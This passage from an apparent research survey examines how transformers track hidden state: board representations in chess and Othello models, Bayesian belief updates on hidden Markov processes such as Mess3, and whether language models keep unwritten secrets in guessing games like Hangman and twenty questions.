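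Rofin and colleagues traced this to three kinds of training signal. *Direct learning* rewards information that improves the prediction at its own position. *Pre-caching* rewards information that later positions use through attention. *Circuit sharing* arises because every position uses the same weights, so a computation useful at one position also runs at the others. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each signal contributed to the representation of a square.

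| Training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, direct learning made no detectable difference, and circuit sharing probably contributed the most. The effect of pre-caching was small but clearly above zero. Training therefore shaped the rough boards partly because later moves use them, as the previous-colour circuit would require.

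## How chess models follow the pieces

Most chess moves change only two squares, whereas a single Othello move can flip discs in several directions. This makes a chess move easy to apply if the reader knows which piece moved, but only some chess notations include this information.

### The same moves in two notations

A square's name combines its column (a to h) with its row (1 to 8). Standard notation gives a letter for the piece, such as N for knight or B for bishop, and the square it moves to. Pawns have no letter. UCI notation, which chess programs use, gives the square the piece leaves and the square it moves to. Here is a common opening in both:

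| Turn | Standard notation | UCI notation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e4 e5 | e2e4 e7e5 |
| 2 | Nf3 Nc6 | g1f3 b8c6 |
| 3 | Bb5 a6 | f1b5 a7a6 |
| 4 | Ba4 | b5a4 |

In standard notation, the last move to a4 is "Ba4", so a4 holds a bishop. In UCI notation, the same move is "b5a4", which shows only that a piece came from b5. An earlier move brought that piece to b5 from f1, and no move had touched f1 before that, so it must be the bishop that starts there. Identifying a piece that has moved ten times this way requires tracing it back through all ten moves.

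A model needs the chain of earlier moves only to work out the type of piece on a square. With a few exceptions, such as castling, the last move that touched a square shows whether it is now occupied and by which player. The shape of a move can also help identify the piece, because only a knight can jump from g1 to f3. Standard notation usually omits the starting square, so "Nf3" doesn't show that g1 is now empty unless the reader knows where the knights were.

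The formal argument that chess is hard to track depends on these chains. In their 2024 paper on state-space models, Merrill and colleagues translated permutations of five objects into UCI moves. The objects are a black rook on a8 and four black queens on b8 to e8. To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, Black makes six moves:

a8a7, c8c6, a7c7, c6a6, c7c8, a6a8.

Between Black's moves, White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. A rook or a queen could make any of Black's six moves, so the shape of the moves doesn't reveal which piece is the rook. After a long series of such swaps, determining whether the rook is back on a8 amounts to solving the word problem for S5, which probably no fixed-depth transformer can do for sequences of every length. In standard notation, rook moves start with R, so Black's most recent one would immediately show where the rook is. Merrill and colleagues note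 that standard notation may make tracking easier.

### Early chess models

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained 12-layer transformers on up to 200,000 games in UCI notation, with one token per square. They tested the models without a probe by taking games after 51 to 100 moves, counting a move by either player as one, then adding a piece's starting square and checking whether the model predicted a legal destination. With the largest training set, the prediction was legal 97.7% of the time for the piece that actually moved next, and 91.9% of the time for another movable piece.

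They also trained versions with the piece's letter in front of the move. This table counts two kinds of illegal prediction in 1,000 positions, for models trained on only 15,000 games:

| Letters in the text | Move impossible for that type of piece | Another piece in the way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 168 | 48 |
| In 25% of training moves, none in the test | 20 | 58 |
| Before every move | 1 | 99 |

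Letters removed nearly all the errors about piece type but didn't help the model avoid blocked paths. With 200,000 games, even the model without letters made only one piece-type error, so it had learned to identify pieces from the moves.

The models also relied on old moves. After training on 50,000 games, the standard model was right 92.9% of the time. A version in which each token could attend only to the latest 50 tokens, or 25 moves, scored 86.0%. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored 73.8%. A model that reliably updated a record of the board after each move would gain little from attending to old moves, so the pattern looks more like recomputation. But the limited version could still have passed information along from token to token, and the LSTM had less than half as many parameters as the transformer.

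Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used linear probes to study models trained on 16 million human games in standard notation, one character at a time. The probes identified the contents of a square with 99.1% accuracy in an 8-layer model and 99.6% in a 16-layer model, compared with about 75% in untrained networks. If errors on different squares were independent, the probes would get the whole board right 56% and 77% of the time. They worked best at layer 6 of the smaller model and layer 12 of the larger one. The larger model therefore spread the computation of the board over twice as many layers instead of completing it as early as it could have.

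The board is easier to read from a chess model's activations at some characters than at others. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) read it at the full stop after each turn number, just before White's move. They found little information about the board at some other characters or in the first layer's output. They also used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many rarely active features without using labels, and found features for single facts, such as a knight on f3.

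To test whether the model uses the board, Karvonen picked a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on its square. The edit raised the share of the 8-layer model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 41.0% to 90.4%. To pass this test, the model mostly has to stop moving the missing piece, so the test is less demanding than the Othello edits, which compared the model's choices with all the legal moves.

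### Ten million games with 75 labels per position

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, trained models to output the complete position after every move instead of predicting the next move. They used 10 million human games from the website Lichess and encoded each move as a single token giving the source square, the target square and any promotion.

Each position has 75 labels: 64 for the squares, one for the player to move, four for castling rights, two for en passant (a special pawn capture) and four for two move counters. A prediction counts as exact only if all 75 are right. The models never receive their earlier predictions as input, so they can't use them as a chain of thought.

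There are three test sets of 10,000 games each:

- *Human games* from a later month, with an average of 69 moves.
- *Random games*, in which both players choose uniformly among the legal moves until the game ends, after 328 moves on average.
- *Shortened random games*, cut to the same lengths as the human games.

Walker and Lyons compared a causal transformer with three recurrent designs: Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, Mamba-3, and SLiCE, whose update matrix mixes the numbers in its state in blocks of eight. They used four model sizes, with about 3, 8, 18 and 40 million parameters. The table gives the percentage of exact positions.

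| Test games | Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Transformer | 26.69 | 74.44 | 99.86 | 99.96 |
| Human | SLiCE | 41.23 | 96.57 | 99.85 | 99.95 |
| Human | Mamba-3 | 51.97 | 98.13 | 99.94 | 99.99 |
| Human | Gated DeltaNet | 49.47 | 99.12 | 99.93 | 99.96 |
| Shortened random | Transformer | 12.38 | 39.10 | 92.51 | 97.38 |
| Shortened random | SLiCE | 19.44 | 74.65 | 94.40 | 96.60 |
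| Shortened random | Mamba-3 | 26.47 | 81.62 | 97.52 | 99.03 |
| Shortened random | Gated DeltaNet | 23.68 | 88.43 | 98.06 | 98.71 |
| Random | Transformer | 2.63 | 8.58 | 59.45 | 72.93 |
| Random | SLiCE | 4.14 | 33.16 | 70.85 | 73.46 |
| Random | Mamba-3 | 5.66 | 33.31 | 68.78 | 81.13 |
| Random | Gated DeltaNet | 5.05 | 36.15 | 56.88 | 61.19 |

With one or two layers, the transformer is well behind all three recurrent models. With four, it has caught up on human games, and with six it beats SLiCE on the shortened random games.

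Extra depth may help the transformer most. A one-layer transformer can combine only the raw moves, but if each further layer doubled the length of the chain it can follow, six layers would cover 64 moves by the same piece. That is more than most games need, since an average human game has 69 moves spread over 32 pieces. The jump from 39.10% to 92.51% between two and four layers fits this explanation. But the deeper models also have wider layers, and the four-layer transformer has more than twice as many parameters as the two-layer one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of size. Doing so would require comparing deep, narrow models with shallow, wide ones.

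### Simpler recurrent updates

Walker and Lyons also trained a less expressive version of each recurrent model. The table shows how many percentage points higher the main version scored than the less expressive one on the shortened random games.

| Main version and simpler version | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiCE with blocks, SLiCE with a diagonal matrix | +9.62 | +22.18 | +7.51 | +5.34 |
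| Mamba-3, Mamba-2 | +3.37 | +13.20 | +3.33 | +3.23 |
| Gated DeltaNet with and without negative eigenvalues | +1.15 | +8.05 | +2.00 | −0.15 |

Only the two versions of Gated DeltaNet have the same number of parameters. But size can't explain all of the advantage of SLiCE with blocks, because its four-layer version, with 18.6 million parameters, beat the six-layer diagonal model, with 27.2 million.

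Formal expressive power doesn't explain all the results either. Recurrences with diagonal matrices have the same TC0 limit as transformers, yet with two layers Mamba-2 scored 68.42% and diagonal SLiCE 52.47%, well above the transformer's 39.10%. Carrying a state from move to move seems to help a shallow model even when the update is simple. With six layers, the transformer did better than both.

### What random games reveal

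The six-layer transformer got every position right in 99.61% of human games but only 76.62% of shortened random games. The lengths and rules are the same, and every move token in the random games also occurs in training, but the positions that arise are different. In human games, for example, the piece that White moves from e1 to g1 is nearly always a castling king. A model that learns many such patterns doesn't need to trace each piece in human games, but the patterns don't hold in random games.

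The models didn't simply memorise games. About 17% of the human test positions follow a move sequence that also occurs in training, but the six-layer models still scored 99.93% to 99.98% on the rest. Any shortcuts they use must therefore be general patterns of human play. Random games might also be harder for other reasons, such as more pieces staying on the board, so the gap between human and random games may overstate how much the models rely on shortcuts.

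On full-length random games, six-layer Gated DeltaNet has the lowest overall score, 61.19%, but it got all 64 squares right 87.44% of the time, compared with 81.25% for the transformer. It lost most of its points on the move counters. Few human games last hundreds of moves, so the models had little practice with high move numbers. After 500 moves, all four models scored 0.00% on exact positions, although 93% to 97% of their individual labels were still right.

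### Opponents that look for mistakes

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers with 12 layers each to predict the next move in chess games written in UCI notation. They then tested each model against an attacker that plays White and picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. The attack succeeds if the model's top choice is ever illegal.

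On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. Yet the attack beat a model trained on 16 million human games in just under 40% of cases when play began from openings in its training data, and in 86.4% when play began after 60 random moves. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model trained on good play steers the game back to familiar positions, which hides its errors. Training on random games did not solve the problem, as the attack beat a model trained on 10 million of them 97.2% of the time.

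The attack succeeds if the model makes a single illegal move anywhere in a game. These figures therefore show that none of the models has learned the rules well enough to follow them in every position, but they don't measure how often a model would fail in normal play.

Many of the models also failed suddenly after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in training. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models don't use a length-independent board representation. A simpler possible cause is that the GPT-2 design learns a separate vector for each position in the text, and the vectors beyond the longest training game were not trained.

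### Does the board in the activations guide the moves?

Balogh and Jelasity also tried an attack that picks moves to make a probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. It was weak, and sometimes did worse than letting the model choose White's moves. When the attack did force an illegal move from the model trained on 16 million human games, the move was also illegal on the probe's board in 81% of cases, so in those cases the model's activations contained a board that ruled out the move it chose. Training models to output the board as well as the next move hardly made them more reliable. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board has little causal influence on the moves in most of their models.

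This seems to contradict Karvonen's edits, but Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer. Karvonen edited the 8-layer model one layer at a time. With an edit at the best layer, near the middle, 85.5% of moves were legal on the altered board. With an edit at the last layer, only 42.5% were, hardly more than the 41.0% without an edit. The model may choose a move using the board in its middle layers, after which the copy in the last layer no longer matters.

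Much less is known about how the model computes the board. In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei proposes an algorithm for a GPT-2-style model trained on standard notation, and describes the mechanism as previously unknown. *Decoding Chess Mastery* (2024) traces how information flows through the model that Toshniwal and colleagues trained, but does not examine how that model represents the board. The results from probes and edits are compatible both with a model that updates rough boards from earlier moves, as Othello-GPT seems to do, and with one that traces each piece back through the move list.

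The swaps that Merrill and colleagues designed could help separate these possibilities. Two games could start with the rook and a queen on each other's squares, relative to the other game, and then continue with identical UCI moves. A researcher could copy the activations for a stretch of the shared moves from one game into the other, leaving the second game's opening unchanged. The model's later answers should follow the copied activations if it builds on a stored board, but stay the same if it traces each piece back to the opening.

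## How transformers update beliefs about a hidden process

In chess and Othello, the moves fully determine the board. Many other sequences leave the state uncertain, so the best a reader can do is assign a probability to each possible state and update the probabilities with every token. Bayes' rule gives the exact update and is normally applied to the previous probabilities, so a transformer that gets the probabilities right might seem to need incremental tracking.

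### A process with three hidden states

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence by moving at random between hidden states and emitting a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols. Researchers often use one called Mess3, which has three states and three symbols. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability $m$, and otherwise stays put. It then emits its current state's most likely symbol (A for state 1, B for state 2 and C for state 3) with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise emits one of the other two at random.

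The observer's *belief state* is the probability of each hidden state given all the symbols so far, written as a row vector $\eta$. Let $T^{(z)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ moves to state $j$ and emits $z$. After the observer sees $z$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

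In an example with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $m = 0.15$, each state starts with probability 1/3, and after an A the belief is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The process may move before the next symbol, which changes the belief to (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). If that symbol is B, which the three states emit with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, multiplying by these gives (0.096, 0.156, 0.052). Dividing by the total, 0.304, gives a new belief of about (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

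Although this update is defined recursively, a model doesn't have to compute it one symbol at a time. If $\pi$ is the starting belief, the belief after $t$ symbols is the product $\pi\, T^{(z_1)} T^{(z_2)} \cdots T^{(z_t)}$, rescaled once at the end. A model could multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, as it can with permutations, or approximate the result without multiplying the matrices.

### A fractal in the residual stream

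Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The *belief-state geometry* of a process is the arrangement of all the beliefs that its sequences can produce. In Mess3, each symbol shrinks and bends the whole triangle of beliefs towards one corner. The next symbol does the same to the result, so the beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller, distorted copies of itself.

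In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3 sequences. They calculated the exact belief for every possible input and fitted a linear map from the 64-dimensional final residual stream to the belief's three probabilities. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so regression can't produce the fractal from arbitrary activations.

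For Mess3, however, the fit can't distinguish a belief about the hidden state from a prediction of the next symbol. Each is a linear function of the other, so a model that represented only the prediction would pass the same test.

A second process emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle began can have 36 different beliefs about the process's hidden state, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the model's representations of these beliefs closely matched the distances between the beliefs themselves ($R^2$ of 0.95), but poorly matched the distances between next-bit predictions (0.31). The model therefore keeps information that it doesn't need for its next prediction.

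Shai and colleagues could recover these beliefs with a linear map only when they joined the activations from all the layers, not from any single layer. This format is awkward for incremental tracking, because a layer at the next position can read only one layer's output from the position before. A single layer might still hold the belief in a nonlinear form.

The fractal comes from the exact beliefs, so any method of computing them will produce it if the model stores them linearly. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the model has a circuit for Bayesian updating. They also say the theory behind their prediction is clearer for recurrent networks, which can't look back at earlier symbols.

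### One correction for each earlier symbol

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) investigated how transformers update beliefs. They trained single-layer transformers on Mess3, using many settings of $\alpha$ and $m$, and examined the residual stream after attention and after the feedforward network. The activations after the feedforward network matched the true belief geometry, while those after attention formed a different fractal.

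They explain the first fractal by what attention can do in one step. It can fetch a contribution from each earlier symbol and add the contributions up, but the contribution from one symbol can't depend on the others. The natural approximation starts from the belief with no evidence and adds a separate correction for each symbol:

$$\tilde\eta_t = \pi + \sum_{n=0}^{t-1} \big(\Pr(S_t \mid z_{t-n}) - \pi\big).$$

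Here $\Pr(S_t \mid z_{t-n})$ is the belief about the current state that would follow from seeing only the symbol $n$ steps back. Old symbols count for less because the process may have moved since. In Mess3, each step multiplies the distance between a belief and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) by $1-3m$, so the sum becomes

$$\tilde\eta_t = \pi + \sum_{n=0}^{t-1} (1-3m)^n \big(\eta^{(z_{t-n})} - \pi\big),$$

where $\eta^{(z)}$ is the belief immediately after seeing $z$ alone. With $m = 0.15$, the factor is 0.55. The table compares the sum with the exact belief for the settings in the earlier example.

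| Symbols so far | Exact belief in states 1, 2 and 3 | Sum of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60%, 20%, 20% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| A B | 32%, 51%, 17% | 35%, 53%, 13% |
| A A A | 79%, 11%, 11% | 83%, 9%, 9% |
| A very long run of As | 82%, 9%, 9% | 93%, 4%, 4% |

The sum is close to the exact belief for short sequences but gives too much confidence when the symbols agree, because it adds each A as new evidence. The feedforward network then corrects the sum by stretching some parts of the first fractal and compressing others so that the points lie near the exact beliefs.

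The trained models match this account in several details. The vectors that attention copies from the three symbols point towards the three corners of a triangle. The attention weights hardly depend on which symbols occur, and fall with distance at about the predicted rate, $(1-3m)^n$. Piotrowski and colleagues compare the predicted and observed fractals in side-by-side plots, without giving a single score. The agreement is close for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and gets gradually worse outside that range. However, the embeddings at the first two positions point in the opposite direction from the one predicted, and the researchers don't know why.

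The best evidence for the theory is a case where it predicts failure. If $m$ is above 1/3, the factor $1-3m$ is negative and the corrections alternate in sign. When $m = 0.5$, the process never stays in the same state, so an A one step back is evidence against state 1. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this pattern, and models with one head did get the geometry wrong. With two heads, the model used one for even distances and the other for odd distances, and their vectors pointed in opposite directions.

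### Longer training doesn't reach the exact belief

A model that kept refining its approximation indefinitely would get ever closer to the exact beliefs. Farrugia-Roberts (2026) tested this in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* by training four-layer transformers on Mess3 sequences of ten symbols, with $\alpha = 0.85$ and $m = 0.05$. With these settings, the simple sum of corrections would give state 3 a probability of −14% after A and B, so the later computation must correct a larger error.

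In 16 models trained for 10 million steps, the error of a linear probe for the exact belief kept falling. In one model trained for 100 million steps, 100 times longer than in the 2024 experiment, the error fell, then rose and seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the model was approaching the best approximation it could represent, and passed slightly closer to the exact beliefs on the way. A simple mathematical version of this idea predicted the levelling off before it appeared, but didn't fit the size of the changes. Only one model was trained this long, though the result is what one would expect if the network can approximate Bayes' rule but not carry it out exactly.

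### The same beliefs in recurrent networks

Comparing transformers with recurrent networks suggests that incremental tracking doesn't affect the geometry of represented beliefs. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and several types of recurrent network on Mess3 and on two processes that no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate. In both the transformers and the LSTMs, the angles between represented beliefs matched the true angles with an $R^2$ of 0.99 to 1.00. Riechers and colleagues describe the networks as behaving "as if" they performed iterative updates. An LSTM can literally update its beliefs this way, but finding the same geometry in a transformer can't show that it does too.

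Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, draw a stronger conclusion from a harder task. Every sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five states, described in a header at the start, so the network had to apply probabilities it had just read. For a nine-layer transformer trained on sequences of 20 observations, the average error in its uncertainty about the next symbol was 0.000075 bits at 20 observations, 0.0125 at 30 and 0.0288 at 50. Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth rise in error after position 20 as strong evidence of a "position-independent recursive algorithm".

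The model can't have made a separate update for each observation in sequence, because its nine layers allow at most nine updates in a row and it was almost exact after 20 observations. It could have combined symbols in pairs or added corrections and refined them, and either method could also get gradually worse on longer sequences. Another experiment shows that the refinement continues to draw on other positions until late in the network. A version trained without attention in the top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at 20 observations, but 1.79 bits at 50.

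In Agarwal and colleagues' comparison, the transformer's error fell between those of two recurrent designs. Mamba had an error of 0.024 bits, a transformer of similar size 0.049 and an LSTM 0.411. They conclude that an LSTM can't carry a belief through a changing process, but the LSTMs that Riechers and colleagues trained did this almost perfectly when every sequence came from the same process. The LSTM probably has difficulty applying a new set of probabilities to each sequence.

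### Language models that read an unfamiliar process

A pretrained language model can learn to predict a hidden Markov process from a long sample in its prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 such processes. Linear probes on the models' activations predicted the exact beliefs with a best $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted beliefs better than the true next-symbol probabilities did.

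They also replaced the belief in the activations at the last ten positions with one from another sequence. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the model's prediction moved to the one that the new belief implies. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. They acknowledge that the replacement might affect the prediction only through the part of the belief that encodes the next symbol.

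The same edit in early layers often failed, even when it covered the last 5,000 positions. Later layers replaced the new prediction with the original one. If those layers had relied only on the edited beliefs, they should have kept the change, so they evidently still had access to information about the actual symbols. The edit may also have missed the form in which they read beliefs.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, dispute that language models carry out the optimal update. They first trained a one-layer transformer on a single three-state process. It learned almost exactly the best linear predictor for a window of eight recent symbols. This predictor adds up a fixed contribution from each symbol. Piotrowski and colleagues found the same kind of sum in attention, except that here it gives scores for the next symbol.

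A probe could read the exact belief from Qwen-3-1.7B's activations, but in the first few layers, replacing the activations did not change the prediction, even where the probe worked well. Among the approximate methods that Dai and colleagues compared, patching in the window predictor's output had the strongest effect. They conclude that language models use finite-window approximations, even where a longer memory would help. The patching result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the window predictor's "belief" is already a set of scores for the next symbol, close to what the model outputs. The model's behaviour is better evidence, because its predictions settled near those of the window predictor on a slowly changing process with unreliable symbols.

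The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Balcells and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as accurately as a predictor that uses only the last three to five symbols. A short window can also approximate the full belief well. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) shows, as a step in a proof, that under certain assumptions a belief computed only from recent observations gets steadily closer to the exact one as the window grows. In the Mess3 example with $m = 0.15$, a symbol ten steps back has only 0.25% of the weight of the current one.

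### A correct belief without the previous one

None of these experiments directly tests whether a deep transformer uses one belief to compute the next. Both studies of language models made their edits at the position that makes the prediction. A better test would edit the belief at only one earlier position and check whether later beliefs change as Bayes' rule predicts. Zhang and Li ran a similar test for permutations in recurrent networks. Deeper transformers might instead combine rough beliefs from many positions, much as Othello-GPT combines rough estimates of the board.

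One-layer models have to recompute the belief at each position. Their only attention step reads the input embeddings, each of which encodes one symbol and its position. The belief at position 9 forms only after this step, so position 10 can't read it. The model instead computes a nearly correct belief at position 10 from the individual symbols, with the help of the feedforward network at that position. A transformer can therefore represent a nearly correct belief at every position without computing any of them from the previous one.

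## What is lost when a state is never written down

A transformer can always recompute a chess position or the order of a shuffled row of objects, because both follow from the text. But if a person asks a model to think of a number between 1 and 10 without saying it, the model can choose freely, and rereading the conversation can't show whether the number was 3 or 7. Guessing games therefore test whether a model keeps any information that isn't in the text.

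### The same text gives the same state

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes-or-no questions about it. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot in the first role generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, without committing to an object. If the user gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object, which couldn't happen if it had settled on one at the start.

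Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, gave a formal version, using a game of rock, paper, scissors. Because the tokens so far, $X_1, \dots, X_t$, determine a model's internal state,

$$ I(\text{State}_t;\, Y_t \mid X_1, \dots, X_t) = 0.$$

The formula means that, given the text, the state adds no information about the next token, $Y_t$. If two games contain the same words up to "I have chosen one", the state can't encode rock in one game and paper in the other. Only the sampling program's choice of each token is random.

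A model could still make the same choice in every game, such as "rock" whenever it reads that prompt. Jahrens and Martinetz argue that training discourages this because it rewards a model for matching the whole range of things people might say next.

### Secret numbers

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model was given ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The test program inserted that reply, so the text was identical in every run. When asked later which option they had chosen, the models spread their answers over all ten. When number 8 was written in the prompt as the secret choice, they gave it a probability of about 99.9%. Once a model's own sampled answer was part of the conversation, it stuck to that choice about 99% of the time.

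Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked about a single number in each conversation, with 200 conversations per number. If a model has a number in mind and answers honestly, the probabilities of "yes" must add up to 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"Is it } i\text{?"}) = 1.$$

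For 11 of the models, the sum was below 0.05, because they answered "no" for almost every number. It was close to 1 for a few, but a sum of 1 doesn't prove that a model has a secret number. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.09 with ten numbers, 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty, so its score with ten was probably a coincidence. More than half of its "yes" answers were for the number 7, which people also often pick.

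### Hangman

In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, had models host the game against a simple program. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fitted the game so far and included the revealed word. To pass, a model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the other four, without having given the word away earlier.

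The experiments also include a medical version of the game, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. The table shows the percentage of games passed, out of 50 for each combination of model and method.

| Game and what the model could read | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman: conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman: conversation and retrieved memories (four systems) | 0–6 | 6–14 | 2–6 | 2–8 |
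| Hangman: conversation and all its earlier reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman: conversation and private notes | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Illness: conversation only | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Illness: conversation and retrieved memories (four systems) | 0–4 | 2–50 | 8–20 | 6–28 |
| Illness: conversation and all its earlier reasoning | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Illness: conversation and private notes | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

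The private notes are a short text that the model rewrites after every turn. The retrieval systems mostly saved what the player had said, such as guessed letters, rather than the secret word.

The models failed in different ways. Given only the conversation, gpt-oss-20b usually rejected every candidate, including the word it revealed in the other branch. In Hangman, gpt-oss-120b often confirmed several candidates. Qwen3-32B tended to reveal the illness, which counted as a failure.

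Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model limited to the public conversation can't guarantee both that the secret stays open and that its answers match a fixed secret. In the proof, two games have the same conversation but different secrets, and the next question needs a different answer in each. The model reads the same text in both games, so it gives the same probabilities and can't guarantee the right answer in both. This holds only if either secret could have been chosen. A model that always chose "planet" would meet both requirements. In practice, gpt-oss-120b often revealed "planet", but models without notes or saved reasoning still failed most of the time.

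### What happened to the secret

A model that fails these tests may never have chosen anything, or it may have chosen something that later positions didn't use. Or it may have written its choice in a reasoning trace that the software then deleted or the model ignored.

Shkolnikov's experiment is the clearest evidence that a model told to choose a secret makes no choice at that point. The activations at "DONE" were the same in every run, so any difference between the models' answers must have arisen later. This also affects how to interpret *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which asked for the secret in a separate copy of the conversation after each turn. GPT-4o's answer changed in 43% of turns when the secret was a number and in 23% when it was something else, such as an animal. Luo and colleagues interpret this as drift in a hidden goal.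 Shkolnikov objects that the question may lead the model to produce an answer rather than reveal one it already had. Models that had only been told to choose showed similar drift, which almost disappeared when the prompt supplied a choice. This makes it more likely that GPT-4o had no fixed secret.

A model might select a favourite number in its deep layers at "DONE" but not use it at later positions when asked for the number. Its answers alone can't rule this out. A researcher would have to find a number in the activations at "DONE" and check whether changing it changes the later answer.

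Many chat products delete a model's reasoning after each reply. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through their ordinary interfaces. In one game, a summary of Gemini 3's reasoning listed "GALAXY" as the secret word. When the player asked about the letter A, the next summary listed "JUNGLE", and the model answered that there was no A. The model had lost its first word when the reasoning that recorded it was deleted. Saving the reasoning fixed most of the failures in Hangman.

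A saved trace doesn't always help. Mozer and colleagues show a conversation in which Gemini 3 Thinking chose 42 in its reasoning, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42, even though the reasoning was still in its input. This is only one example, so it doesn't show how often this happens. *Lying to Win* (2026), a test of deception based on twenty questions, requires the model to write its chosen object in every reply, so the choice is at least clear.

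### Consistent answers without a secret

A model can play many guessing games without choosing a secret. In a higher-or-lower game, as Mozer and colleagues point out, it only has to give answers that leave at least one number possible, and it can work out the valid range from the conversation. The branching test in Hangman is stricter because it compares answers across branches. A model could say "yes" to a different word in each branch without contradicting itself within any of them, and a player who sees only one conversation would not notice.

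Models don't always manage this easier task. In another example from Mozer and colleagues, Gemini 3 Fast answered "lower" to a guess of 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70. In the study by Luo and colleagues, another model checked the answers for contradictions and found none in GPT-4o's games, even though GPT-4o kept changing the secret it reported. It found contradictions in 81% of DeepSeek-V3.1's number games, but in only 29% when DeepSeek reasoned before answering. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) also scores twenty questions this way, ending the game when an answer contradicts earlier ones.

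Huang and colleagues tested consistency over much longer games, asking up to 250 questions that compared a secret object with others, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o reached the end without a contradiction in only 13.5% of games. They attribute the failures mainly to the lack of a stored secret. But when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, GPT-4o still finished only 27.5% of games, so most of the failures must have another cause.

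In a third test, models had to think of four numbers and then follow a series of instructions for copying, moving and removing them. If a model follows the steps correctly, the last remaining number matches one it set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, the models that attempted the task succeeded 0% to 26% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, succeeded in all 150 trials. But all the instructions were still in the conversation, so DeepSeek-R1 could have made up four numbers at the end and applied every step to them.

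The newest models in these experiments, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, do no better than the older ones at keeping a choice they haven't written down. More capable models may contradict themselves less often, but the limit on unwritten choices comes from the architecture.

### When a meaning settles too late

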